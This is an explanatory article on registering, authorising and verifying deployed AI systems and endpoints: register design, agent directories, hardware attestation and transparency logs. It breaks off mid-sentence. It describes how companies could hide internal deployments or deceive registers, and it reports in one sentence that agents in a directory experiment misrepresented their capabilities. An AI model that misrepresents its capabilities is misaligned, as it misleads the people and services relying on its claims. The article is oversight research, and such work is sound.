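# Registration and authorisation of deployed AI systems and endpoints

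## What registering and authorising an AI deployment means

Registering AI deployments means keeping a list of the AI systems that are running, the addresses where people and software can reach them, and the people responsible for them. Authorisation is the decision to let a system run. Both are old tools of regulation. Aircraft carry tail numbers, food plants register with the authorities, and nuclear reactors need a licence before they start. Their use for AI is more recent. A few governments have opened registers for particular classes of system or developer, companies keep inventories of the systems they run, and engineers are building directories that software agents use to find one another.

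A model is a set of files, and its owner can copy it, start it in a dozen data centres and change its instructions in an afternoon. When a copy does harm, somebody needs to find out which copy it was, who was running it and whom to call to have it switched off. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that an investigator may currently have no way to learn any of this.

### Models, systems, deployments and endpoints

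People use "model" and "system" loosely, including in many laws. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that the definitions in those documents were often ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly about where a model ends and a system begins. Under their working definition for today's neural networks, a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture, which fixes how a computer calculates with them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that joins the parts.

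On this definition, the system includes any database it consults and the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before each conversation. An operator can therefore greatly change how a system behaves without changing the model, and this affects who is responsible for the result. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the court convicted the developers of an application named AlienChat over obscene output because their own components had elicited it from the underlying model. An investigator relying on a register that listed only the model would have gone to the wrong company.

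Similarly, under *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Which software counts as an "AI system" is less settled. According to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), the European Commission excluded linear and logistic regression in its February 2025 guidelines, included old-fashioned expert systems, and conceded that no exhaustive list is possible.

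A deployment is a model that someone has made available for use, whether to the public, to paying customers or only to the developer's own staff and software. Stix and Pistillo (2025) found in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that "deploy" can in most cases be read to cover more than public or commercial release. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) also counts supply "for own use" as putting a system into service.

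In engineering terms, deploying a model means attaching physical computing resources to it so that it can answer requests, according to Google Cloud's documentation. The requests go to an endpoint, which is a network address. An operator can put the same model behind several endpoints, such as one for testing and one for production, or put two models behind one endpoint and gradually shift traffic from the old one to the new one. During that shift, two users who send requests to the same endpoint may get answers from different models.

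A single AI model can have dozens of addresses. For Claude Sonnet 5, which the AI company Anthropic launched on 30 June 2026, AWS's documentation page *Claude Sonnet 5* lists two types of endpoint on Amazon's cloud. One is available in 35 regions and the other in five, and each address includes the region's name, so the model has 40 addresses with this one cloud company. There are also five routing identifiers. A customer who sends a request to London using the European identifier may get the answer from a machine in Frankfurt, Stockholm, Milan, Paris, Spain, Ireland or London itself. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists three other routes to the company's models: its own interface, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic also states that models with the same snapshot date, which is a version stamp in the name, are identical on every platform.

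A register with one row per model would need a single row for all of this, while a register with one row per endpoint would need 40 for Amazon alone, plus another whenever Amazon opened the model in a new region. Chan and colleagues want identifiers at a finer level still, for each *instance* of a system, by which they mean roughly one user's chat session. A busy endpoint serves many instances at once.

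### Putting a fact on record and giving permission

Registration puts a fact on record, whereas authorisation gives permission. People often confuse the two, sometimes because a seller wants them to. The FDA, the American regulator of food, drugs and medical devices, warns that an entry in its device database does not denote approval, clearance or authorisation of a factory or its products. The agency issues no registration certificates, but misleading ones spread after 2020, when imports of protective equipment surged during the COVID-19 pandemic and many new companies registered. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a firm that creates an impression of official approval by pointing to its registration number has misbranded its product.

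One law can require both registration and authorisation. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation. Companies must register every substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, and substances of high concern also need authorisation.

The same contrast appears in the duties a law can place on an operator. Under a duty to notify, the operator may go ahead once it has filed a notice, even if no official ever reads it, whereas an operator that needs a permit must wait for as long as its application goes unanswered. Some laws combine the two. In merger control, many countries require firms to notify the authority and wait for a fixed period, after which they may proceed unless it objects.

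McKernon and colleagues propose a national register of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, and deliberately exclude licensing. Developers would file an entry before public deployment, check it twice a year and pay a share of their annual turnover if they failed to comply. Businesses would have to verify that any frontier model they use is registered. This would give registration some of the force of a permit, because no business could lawfully use an unregistered model. But nobody would judge whether a model is safe, so a developer could register a dangerous model and still comply if the entry was truthful.

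A permit system requires more of the state than a register does. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* argues that licensing would need a dedicated agency and clear standards for testing before sale, which could take years to set up, and that the cost might fall hardest on small developers. It adds that many of these concerns also apply to registration, though they are weaker for a register that requires only facts the developer already has.

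Registers also differ in who keeps them. Public authorities keep some, such as the EU's register of high-risk systems and New York's register of developers. Organisations keep others to track what they run themselves. In Google Cloud, for example, a customer's model must appear in the customer's own model registry before anyone can deploy it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) goes further and recommends an inventory of every AI identity (an account or credential under which an AI system acts), with a named human owner for each. Before a system starts, its owner would have to justify it, pass a security review and enter it in the inventory. That process combines registration and authorisation, although they are separate acts. The third kind of register, the network directory, lets one software agent find another's address and what it offers. An agent may be listed there without anyone having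 approved it.

### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

Registers and approvals in software rest on a few tools from cryptography.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing a single parameter in a model changes its hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given hash. A register can therefore identify a model of several hundred gigabytes with one line of text, and its keeper doesn't need a copy of the model.

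A *signing key* is a secret number with a matching public key, which the owner can give to anyone. To sign a document, software computes the document's hash and combines it with the secret key to produce a *signature*. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the document and the key. The check fails if someone later changes the document, and nobody can feasibly forge a signature that passes it without the secret key. An approver who signs "the model with this hash may run at this address until 31 December" has given a permission that a machine can verify.

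Anyone relying on a public key also needs to know whose it is. A *certificate* is a signed statement, from a party that others already trust, that a public key belongs to a given person, organisation or internet address. It normally has an expiry date. Web browsers rely on certificates when they show that a connection to a bank's site is secure.

These tools prove less than people often assume. A valid signature shows that someone used the key, but not that the key's owner used it or that the signed statement is true. A certificate for an address shows that the address is genuine, but not which model is answering there. Chan and colleagues describe an attacker who attaches a genuine identifier to his own system, and a signature on the identifier alone would not expose him.

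### Approval and disclosure

A hypothetical company, Larkfield, has trained one model and runs it in three places. Customers use a public interface, which has filters on inputs and outputs and a system prompt instructing the model to refuse dangerous requests. Larkfield's own researchers use an internal research service, which has no filters, can read the company's code and can start training runs. The third place is an evaluation environment, where testers try to make the model misbehave. The parameters are the same in all three, so their hashes match, but these are three systems at three endpoints, with different risks.

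Five people might have a say over whether an endpoint runs at Larkfield: the head of engineering, the head of security, the head of safety, the chief executive, and an auditor from another firm. The three heads report to the chief executive, who can dismiss them. The auditor does not report to the chief executive, though Larkfield pays the auditor. Larkfield could let one of the five approve an endpoint alone or set a quorum, a minimum number who must agree.

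Whether the right people approved a deployment is a separate question from whether the people entitled to know about it actually know. A deployment can meet both conditions, only one, or neither.

| | Disclosed | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorised** | The approvers pass the customer interface and Larkfield announces it. | The approvers pass the research service and tell nobody outside. |
| **Unauthorised** | A product team publicly opens a trial version before anyone has signed it off. | An engineer starts a copy of the model on spare servers for a private project. |

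The engineer's copy is what most people picture when they hear of an unapproved AI system. *Who Governs the Machine?* calls this type a "shadow" AI identity. The product team's trial seems stranger, but a deadline and a slow review are enough to cause it. Running the trial openly does not make it approved, just as an entry in the FDA's database does not mean a face mask is approved.

Whether a deployment is registered or authorised depends on whose requirements are being applied. A deployment that has every signature Larkfield requires is still unauthorised if the law requires a state permit and Larkfield has none. A developer can also disclose information without publishing it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, accept that a developer may have fair reasons to withhold some information from the public. For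 example, figures on how much computing power goes to internal work could reveal research strategy to competitors. They suggest publishing short summaries and giving the sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties.

The research service deserves the most attention, because internal approval rules do nothing to prevent that kind of secrecy. Suppose Larkfield's servers won't start anything without signatures from all three heads and the chief executive. If all four sign, the service starts with a faultless record, even though no regulator or member of the public has heard of it. Requiring more signatures from inside the company would make the rogue engineer's project harder, but it wouldn't make the research service any less secret.

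Outsiders are unlikely to discover an internal system by chance either. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that people learn about a product on the market through user reports, press coverage, independent research and competitors' curiosity, whereas an internal system leaves no such traces. Information leaves the company only when the company releases it. Kwon and Casper describe internal versions that lack the usual refusals, have access to private code and can launch training runs, much like Larkfield's research service. The public knows that Anthropic's Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development" because Anthropic published that statement, which Charnock and colleagues cite.

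Researchers disagree about which cases count as internal. Kwon and Casper, like Stix and Pistillo, mean systems available only within the organisation that developed them. Charnock and colleagues object that this leaves out a model that a company sells to the public and also uses to write its own training code, so they count any model that does privileged work inside the developer, such as research, evaluation or maintaining core infrastructure. Their objection is sound for a register that lists models, but much weaker for one that lists deployments. Larkfield's research service is an internal deployment whatever the company sells to customers, and it needs its own entry.

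This kind of secrecy ends only when someone outside has a right to be told or a part in the decision. Larkfield could give the auditor a veto over the research service, so that at least one outsider would know the service exists. But if the auditor's contract forbade passing that information on, the regulator still would not know about the service.

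## What a register records and who keeps it

Larkfield could describe everything it runs in one entry or in two dozen, depending on what the register counts as a single item. That choice also limits which questions people can answer using the register. New York's register lists developers, the EU's lists high-risk systems, and McKernon and colleagues want one that lists frontier models.

| One entry for each | A reader can find out | A reader still cannot tell |
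|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which companies to contact or inspect | What any of them runs |
| Model | Which trained parameters exist and who made them | Where copies run, and with which filters and instructions |
| System | Which model, instructions and tools someone has joined together, and why | How many copies run, and at which addresses |
| Endpoint | Where requests go, who operates that address and which safeguards apply there | Which user's session did the harm |
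| Instance | Which session acted, and which other sessions it started | What else the operator runs |

Whether a register shows Larkfield's research service depends on the unit of registration. In a register of developers, Larkfield's single entry is the same before and after the service starts. A register of models does not show the service either, because the model has the same hash in all three places where Larkfield runs it. The service appears once each system has its own entry. If each endpoint has one too, the register also shows when Larkfield opens the service at a second address, for example to give contractors access.

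### The price of detail

Suppose Larkfield sells its model with two safeguard settings, the standard filters and a looser version for vetted security firms. It offers both in four regions, through its own interface and two cloud companies, which makes 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 endpoints. Larkfield updates the model every fortnight, and each update changes the model version recorded for every endpoint. If each endpoint has its own entry, the register needs 24 × 26 = 624 entry changes a year, compared with 26 if the whole product has a single entry.

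Software can handle this easily. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a prototype register that took more than 19,000 registrations a second. Human review is slower. If a reviewer needs half an hour for each change, 624 changes take 312 hours, or about eight working weeks, while 26 take 13 hours. Operators also fall behind on documentation. Chan and colleagues noted in April 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without ever updating its system card, which describes the system's tests and limits.

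A single entry saves work, but nobody reading it could tell which endpoints have the looser filters. Larkfield could instead write one entry for each class of endpoints that share a model version, safeguards and permitted users, and list their addresses in it. Its 24 endpoints form two classes of twelve, which means 52 changes a year. If Larkfield updates its European endpoints on Monday and its Asian ones on Thursday, however, an entry covering both is wrong about one group for three days. The entry could name both versions during a changeover and give a date by which the old one must be gone. An endpoint that differs in any other way should leave the class and get its own entry.

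Some changes call for a new entry and others only for a correction. Chan and colleagues would give a system a new identifier, linked to the original, when its underlying model changes or when a customer fine-tunes it (trains it further on extra data). That rule is too narrow for authorisation, because Larkfield could switch off every filter on its customer interface without changing the model. A better test is whether the approvers might have decided differently if they had known of the change. Weaker safeguards, new tools or a wider group of users would then need a new entry and fresh approval, while a new telephone number would need only a correction. A fortnightly update would also need a new entry and approval, unless the approvers had agreed in advance to routine updates of a defined kind.

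When an entry changes, the old version should stay readable, because someone investigating a March accident needs to see the entry as it stood then. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype register for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The register permanently stores the description of each version under its hash.

### A complete entry

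An entry for Larkfield's research service might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | LKF-0012, replacing LKF-0009 |
| Accountable person | Head of engineering, with a telephone number that someone answers day and night |
| Model version | Update of 28 September 2026, SHA-256 hash 7c1e…90ab (64 characters in full) |
| Safeguards | No input or output filters; staff log in with a hardware key; two years of request logs |
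| Address | research.larkfield.example, open only to the company network |
| Permitted scope | Forty named researchers; may read company code and start training runs within a fixed computing budget; no customer data |
| Approvals | Heads of engineering, security and safety, and the chief executive, all on 30 September 2026 |
| Expiry | 31 December 2026 |
| Status | Active since 1 October 2026 |

The identifier must never be reassigned to another system, because old logs would then point to the wrong one. The accountable person should be able to have the service switched off, so a press office or shared mailbox is not enough. The model version needs a hash because an operator can point a label such as "latest" at new files at any time. An inspector can use the address to test whether the rest of the entry is true.

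In the safeguards field, Larkfield states that the service has no filters. If Larkfield had left the field blank, a reader couldn't tell whether the service had no filters or somebody had forgotten to list them.

The permitted scope covers who may use the service and what the service may do. Pautsch and colleagues want permissions in a form that software can check, so their entries declare access to networks, files, tools and data. One of their sample entries bars a code-review agent from writing directly to the main copy of the code. Each approver should sign the whole entry, so that widening the scope later invalidates the signatures.

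An entry's status changes only when someone updates it, whereas its expiry date takes effect automatically. The AgentHub prototype has four states: active, deprecated (still usable but being phased out), retired and revoked. It logs every change with a time and a reason, and it must not offer retired or revoked versions to anyone looking for an agent. A register of authorisations also needs a state for entries awaiting approval, so that people don't assume every listed entry is authorised.

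### Identifiers for single sessions

Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance its own ID. They define an instance by its user and its context window, which is the text available to the model during one session. If the user asks for a different answer to the same question, the conversation branches and a new instance begins.

An ID consists of an identifier and attributes. The identifier combines a code for the system with a code for the instance. Attributes are any information that might help someone who deals with the instance. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest three: the system card, a database of incidents involving the system, and links to the IDs of instances that created this one or were created by it.

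Those links matter most in their example of a telephone scam. A user tells an agent to make fraudulent calls, and the agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps run by different AI companies. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID alongside its calls. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could also ask internet providers to trace the connections, so IDs might only save time. The scammer could also avoid IDs by choosing an AI company that doesn't issue them or by running the agents himself, unless the telephone company refuses to connect agents without IDs.

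Since the scammer does not want to carry an ID, the pressure to do so would have to come from others. Governments want to investigate fraud and could make banks ask for IDs before large transactions. Companies that offer online services want to stop malfunctioning agents. A company can already cancel an agent's access to its own service, but the agent can then go elsewhere. An ID would let several services report the same agent to its deployer. Businesses could also refuse to deal with agents that lack IDs. Chan and colleagues compare this with secure web connections, which became normal without central enforcement, partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked them. They recommend only limited trials, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services.

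IDs at this level also create risks that an endpoint entry does not. Outsiders could track an ID wherever it appears, much as advertisers track people with cookies, and learn a lot about the user. A government could force the deployer to identify the user. If someone else misuses the ID, an innocent user may be blamed.

Session IDs add little for undisclosed deployments. Larkfield's research service could issue one for every session, but no outsider would receive it if the session interacted only with Larkfield's own machines. Session IDs are more useful once an agent has acted in the outside world. Even then, an endpoint entry and the operator's logs would often identify the same user, though this would take longer if the agent had spread its work over several companies.

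### Directories that agents read

*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five of the directories that software agents use to find one another. Five of its authors also worked on NANDA, one of the directories compared, so the comparison isn't wholly independent.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Its registry lists the servers that provide those tools, not the AI systems that use them. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* lists Anthropic, GitHub, PulseMCP and Microsoft among the registry's backers. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) needs no central list because each operator publishes an Agent Card, a small file at a standard place on the agent's own site. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is a managed directory where a company tracks its agents and sets rules for their access.

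Other schemes are at an earlier stage. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes the NANDA index, which holds very short records that point to longer signed documents called AgentFacts. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) is one person's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet but has not endorsed the draft. Zhang and colleagues describe a design in which a central "root" lists trusted registries, and those registries list the agents.

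| Directory | What an entry holds | How it changes | Who controls it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP registry | Description of a tool server and where to get it | Publisher adds a version; other programs copy it | Publisher, who must prove control of the name; maintainers can remove entries | In use, as a preview |
| A2A Agent Card | Skills, endpoint and login method | Operator edits the file | Operator | In use |
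| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | A company's agents and their access rules | Company manages each agent from start to retirement | Company | In use |
| NANDA | Short record with pointers; endpoints, skills and certificates in AgentFacts | Record rarely, AgentFacts at any time | Index signs records; outside issuers sign AgentFacts | Design, partly prototyped |
| AgentHub | Skills, endpoints, permissions, evidence | New snapshot for each version, plus a status log | Undecided | Prototype |
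| IETF draft | Permanent identifier, proof of hardware, state | Registrar files changes | One operator, several competing registrars | Individual draft |
| Zhang and colleagues' design | Endpoint, skills, certificates, expiry, status | Search services copy from registries | Root admits registries; registries admit agents | Prototype |

Unlike the Larkfield entry, most of these records have no field for who approved an agent or what it may be used for. They describe only what it can do and how to reach it. AgentHub comes closest with its declared permissions. The IETF draft has deliberately moved away from accountability. Its April version, also by Drake, had an optional field for a human operator's email address and compared the system to a birth certificate office. The October version forbids contact details in the record and leaves capabilities and certifications to other services. It also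 gives nobody the power to revoke an identity, so an agent is listed as either operational or voluntarily decommissioned. Such a record could help an investigator follow one agent through changes of owner and hardware, but it would not identify anyone to contact, and an authority could not use it to withdraw permission.

Descriptions written by an agent's own operator may also be wrong. Pautsch and colleagues ran eight A2A agents with overlapping skills and tested 24 requests, each with one best match. A search of the Agent Cards ranked the right agent first 83% of the time and took about half a second. When the system also interviewed the leading candidates, the right agent appeared in the top three slightly more often (99% instead of 96%), but it came first only 74% of the time and a search took 101 seconds. Pautsch and colleagues also saw agents misrepresent their capabilities. Eight agents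 are too few to estimate how often that would happen in a large directory, but the results give little reason to think questioning an agent can replace evidence from someone else.

Registers differ even more in how long their information stays valid. Raskar and colleagues criticise A2A cards for having no field for this. In their own scheme, a fixed endpoint address is valid for one to six hours and a rotating one for five to fifteen minutes. An address from an "adaptive resolver", a dispatcher that chooses a machine for each request, is valid for 30 to 60 seconds. They keep the index small so that it rarely needs to change, and limit each record to 120 bytes. That limit looks optimistic, since the three web addresses in their sample record take up 158 bytes as plain text.

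The same paper claims revocation in under a second, using credentials that last less than five minutes. A client that relied only on the expiry time could keep accepting a withdrawn credential for most of those five minutes. To reject it sooner, the client would have to check a list of withdrawn credentials at every contact. The MCP registry has a similar weakness, because most users see copies of it. Once an entry is published, generally only its status can change, and Model Context Protocol only recommends that those who maintain copies keep that status up to date. A server that the registry's maintainers have marked "deleted", typically because it is spam, malicious or illegal, may therefore remain listed in a copy.

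### One keeper or several

A central register gives a regulator one place to search and makes duplicates easier to catch. The April version of Drake's draft allowed several registry operators and let any organisation with a domain name run its own registry. The October version has one operator and one list, to make duplicates easier to catch. At the draft's two highest levels of assurance, each identity needs its own physical security chip or token, so that nobody can cheaply create thousands of identities. But with several independent registries, the owner of one chip could obtain an identity from each.

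But everyone then depends on one keeper. When Model Context Protocol (2025) launched its registry, it did not guarantee that the data would last, and as of July 2026 the documentation still included a warning that data might be reset. A keeper can also withdraw support. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud API Registry release notes*, the company opened that registry as a preview in December 2025 and stopped supporting MCP servers in it on 30 July 2026. Customers could still reach the servers of supported services, so a register can stop covering systems that are still running. Drake proposes storing a protected copy of the register so that a successor could take over without renumbering anyone.

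Central removal can also disrupt more than its target. Pautsch and colleagues recall the "left-pad" incident at npm, a central library of software packages, where the removal of one trivial package disrupted thousands of projects. An authority that removes a widely used AI system from its register could cause similar disruption if other software checks the register before connecting.

Federated registers spread this power among several keepers. In the design by Zhang and colleagues, a registry adds its own ending to each agent's name, so an agent at abc.com becomes abc.com.atiagent.cn, and anyone can see which registry vouches for it. If a registry turns malicious, the root withdraws its trust and alerts the search services. This also leaves that registry's honest agents without a trusted registry. The root keeps no list of agents, so a regulator who wanted to count them would have to ask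 every registry.

Federation can also help a company keep information private. NANDA lets a company's record point only to the company's own directory, and Raskar and colleagues accept that outsiders would then have poorer information about those agents. heise online's *MCP Registry launched* reports that communities and companies can set up private sub-registries alongside the central one. Larkfield could enter its research service in a private register and keep every field up to date, and the regulator would still not know about the service.

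Having several registrars doesn't guarantee that they are honest. Drake concedes that a dishonest registrar could invent hardware evidence, and that the central list would catch a repeated entry but not a fabricated one. Competition between registrars might make this worse, because applicants can choose the one that checks the least.

A small central register seems better for accountability. It would hold the identifier, the operator, the accountable person, the status and the expiry date, while the operator could keep the longer description. If the central entry also contained a hash of that description, the operator could not change it unnoticed. AGNTCY, another directory that Singh and colleagues examined, uses hashes similarly, so any server can hold a copy of a record and readers can check that nobody has altered it. These measures would not prevent a company from hiding a system by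 leaving it unregistered.

### Who may read the entries

If anyone can read a register, customers can check a supplier's claims, and journalists and researchers can look for what the authorities have missed. But publishing a system's address also makes it easier to attack. Raskar and colleagues warn that fixed endpoints are easier to overwhelm with junk traffic, which is one reason they want addresses that change. Publishing the address of Larkfield's customer interface adds little risk, because customers need it anyway. Publishing the research service's address would help an intruder who had already got into the company network, and there is little reason to do it. The service still needs a proper login even if its address is kept secret.

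Rotating the address would protect the service from outsiders but also make an inspector's work harder. If the register entry names only a dispatcher, the inspector knows where to send a request but not which machine will answer it. A regulator would also need access to the dispatcher's records.

Under Drake's draft, the public can look up an identity but never sees contact details or hardware fingerprints, and an agent can opt out of all but a minimal response. Each identifier contains 20 random consonants, which allows about 3.76 × 10²⁵ combinations, so nobody can compile the whole list by guessing. That protects agents from mass attacks, but it also prevents outsiders from counting the agents or finding out who runs most of them. A public register of deployments would need a list that people can browse, even if each entry were short.

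Searches can also reveal confidential information, as when a company that looks up agents for drug discovery shows something about its plans to whoever runs the directory or the agent's site. NANDA offers a second copy of the AgentFacts on a neutral host, so that the agent's operator doesn't see who is asking. Raskar and colleagues estimate that this adds 30 to 60 milliseconds to each search, and they list the feature as only partly specified.

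Chan and colleagues suggest showing different fields to different readers, with a user's identity, for example, open only to public authorities. Larkfield's entry could work the same way. The public would see the identifier, company, one-line purpose, status and expiry date, while the regulator would see everything, including the address and the missing filters. Nobody else outside Larkfield could then check the service against its entry, even if the regulator had no staff to do so.

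## Proving that a running endpoint matches its entry

In the entry for its research service, Larkfield gives a hash that begins 7c1e and states that the service has no filters. An inspector can send the service a question and read the answer, but the answer does not show which files produced it. The inspector can get evidence from the machine itself, if it has suitable hardware, or try to infer the model from its answers. Hardware evidence is much firmer but requires the operator's cooperation, while inference requires only access to the endpoint and something to compare the answers with.

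### From the files to the connection

Suppose a bank uses Larkfield's customer interface and wants to know that it is getting the registered system. Larkfield starts by listing every file that affects the answers: the weights (the model's parameters), the program that runs them, the operating system, the filters and the system prompt. Software hashes each file, then hashes the list of hashes, so that 64 characters represent the whole system. Anything missing from the list can change unnoticed. For example, if the service fetches its system prompt from a database every morning, an employee can rewrite the prompt without changing the hash. Larkfield keeps its weights secret, so the bank can't recompute the hash and must trust either whoever drew up the list or an auditor who has examined the files.

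The approvers then sign the hash, and the bank has to trust the people who control their signing keys.

Next, Larkfield loads the files onto a machine that can produce an *attestation*, a signed statement by the hardware about which software it has loaded. When the machine starts, code built into the chip hashes the next program before running it. That program hashes the one after it, and so on. At each step the chip updates a running value:

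new value = H(old value, hash of the next program)

H is the hash function. Software can't set this value directly or reset it without a restart, so the final value depends on every program in the sequence and their order. The last program hashes the weights and loads them only if they match the signed list. Hashing a 400-gigabyte model at two gigabytes a second takes 200 seconds. The chip then signs the final value with a secret key that can be traced to the manufacturer. The bank must trust the manufacturer to protect its keys and to build chips that resist tampering, since Larkfield has the machine in its own building. If the model runs on separate AI chips, they must attest too. Otherwise the main processor could pass a genuine check and send the work to unchecked hardware.

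The bank also needs to know that its connection ends at the attested machine. If the connection relied only on an ordinary web certificate, Larkfield could fetch a genuine attestation from a correctly configured machine and pass it to the bank while a different machine answered the questions. To prevent this, the attested machine creates its own pair of keys, keeps the secret key in protected memory and includes the hash of the public key in its attestation. A certificate issuer checks the attestation and certifies the public key. Another machine cannot complete the connection because it lacks the secret key. The bank must trust the issuer to have checked the attestation. It must also trust the attested program not to leak the secret key or forward questions elsewhere, and somebody can confirm that only by reading the program.

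Finally, the bank's own software checks the connection. It sends a random number that the chip must include in its signed statement, so Larkfield can't reuse an old one. It then verifies the manufacturer's signature and the certificate, and looks up the hash in the register to see whether the entry is active and hasn't expired. At this point the bank relies on the register's keeper and on whoever wrote the checking software. If Larkfield wrote that software, it could turn the checks off with an update.

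With all five steps in place, an engineer at Larkfield could not secretly remove a filter or swap in a cheaper model, because the bank's software would reject the new hash. But the evidence covers only what the machine loaded, so an intruder who exploits a bug in a running program may change what that program does without changing the value in the chip.

Attestation also identifies software but does not show that it behaves well. A model with a dangerous flaw has a hash like any other, and an attestation for the unfiltered research service would be just as valid as one for the customer interface. Evidence about behaviour has to come from testing, and a matching hash shows that the served files are the ones tested, provided the hash covers the filters and system prompt as well as the weights. A match on the weights alone would wrongly suggest that tests of Larkfield's filtered interface also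 apply to its research service.

### How a transparency log works

The bank's check depends on the register showing everyone the same entry. A dishonest keeper could show the bank one entry and the regulator another, or rewrite the March entry after an accident in March. A *transparency log* makes both detectable. It is a public list that the keeper can add entries to, but nobody can remove or alter an entry unnoticed.

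The log arranges its hashes in a tree. In a log with eight entries, software hashes each entry to get h1 to h8, then hashes them in pairs, so that h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together. It hashes those results in pairs to get h1234 and h5678, then hashes these two to get a single value, the *root*. The keeper signs and publishes the root. Changing one letter of any entry would change the root.

An *inclusion proof* lets the keeper show that an entry is in the log without sending the whole log. For entry 3, the keeper supplies h4, h12 and h5678. The bank hashes entry 3 and combines the result with h4 to get h34, then with h12 to get h1234, and then with h5678 to get a root. If this matches the signed root, entry 3 is in the log.

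Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a log of one million entries needs about 20 hashes. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 20 × 32 = 640 bytes. A log of a billion entries would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

A *consistency proof* shows that the keeper has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose the bank saved the root when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The keeper supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The bank combines h1234 and h56, which should give the old root. It then combines h56 with h78, and h1234 with the result, which should give the new root. If both roots match, the first six entries can't have changed, because both calculations use the same two hashes for them.

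The keeper could still maintain two logs, each internally consistent, and show one to the bank and the other to the regulator. Outside organisations called *witnesses* guard against this. Each witness keeps a record of the last root it signed, asks for a consistency proof whenever the log grows, and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. The bank accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

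The number of signatures required determines how many dishonest witnesses a keeper needs to pass off two versions of the log. With five witnesses and a minimum of three signatures, the keeper needs six signatures in total. One dishonest witness is enough, because it can sign both versions while the four honest witnesses are split between them. If the bank requires four signatures, the keeper needs eight. Two dishonest witnesses and three honest ones can supply only seven, so the deception fails. But the log then stalls whenever two witnesses are offline.

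*Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026) applies similar methods to a register of AI systems. Like Drake's proposal, it is an individual draft submitted to the IETF. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, and the register's keeper corrects a mistake by adding a new entry. The keeper must publish a signed summary of the latest state at least once a day, and immediately after recording an incident or a suspension. An outside timestamp service and a separate archive would let readers confirm when each summary existed.

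The draft also lets an operator commit to a fact without publishing it. For each field, software hashes together the field's name, its value and a *salt* (a long random number). Larkfield could publish the hash for the research service's address and give the address and salt only to the regulator. The regulator could then recompute the hash to confirm that Larkfield had recorded this address when it published the hash and had not altered it since. If no salt were used, an intruder could discover the address by hashing every plausible one until one matched.

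None of these proofs can reveal an omission. If Larkfield never enters its research service, every inclusion proof and consistency proof will still be valid, and honest witnesses will sign every root. Reilly concedes that "registers cannot detect a determined liar", although they can record when the lie was told and whose key signed it. The draft therefore adds a periodic signed statement of what the register is meant to cover and how the operator looked for systems that it should include. An inspector would still have to find the research service by other means, but Larkfield would then have signed a dated false statement. That risk should make a company more careful about what it signs.

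### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has combined attestation and a public log in a working service. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system for AI requests that need larger models than a phone or laptop can run. The system is meant to keep a user's data out of reach of everyone else, including Apple. Willison (2024), in *11th June 2024*, quotes the company's promise that devices will send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software. Apple records that software in an append-only log. The user's device does the job of the bank's checking software and sends nothing to a server running a version that isn't in the log.

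According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, outside researchers can list the logged releases, verify the log's consistency, download the programs and start a release in a virtual machine on their own computer. The virtual machine runs the server software with only minor changes. According to a copy of Apple's announcement on the ComputerBase forum, Apple has up to 90 days to publish a version after logging it, so a version could handle users' data for three months before anyone outside Apple could inspect it.

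The security firm Trail of Bits approves of the hardware, which uses the same protections as the iPhone to ensure that only legitimate code runs. But Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) warns that attestation offers users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple also writes both the server software and the device software that checks it. Apple therefore fills most of the roles that were split among separate parties in the Larkfield example, where the bank had to trust each of them.

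The log is still useful because an Apple engineer who wanted to add spying software would have to either list it publicly, where researchers could find it, or obtain the attestation keys. But if Apple itself decided to deceive its users, it could in principle sign a false attestation for a server running other software, and the log would not reveal this. An AI company that copied the design would do better to use another firm's chips and let outsiders write the checking software.

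### Binding an agent to a user and a device

A register of agents must also connect each agent to the person responsible for it. *MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) describes a registration protocol that does this with signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. A central Provider keeps the register. The user first creates an account and obtains a certificate for a public key, and the Provider checks the user's real-world identity through an outside service.

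To register an agent, the user:

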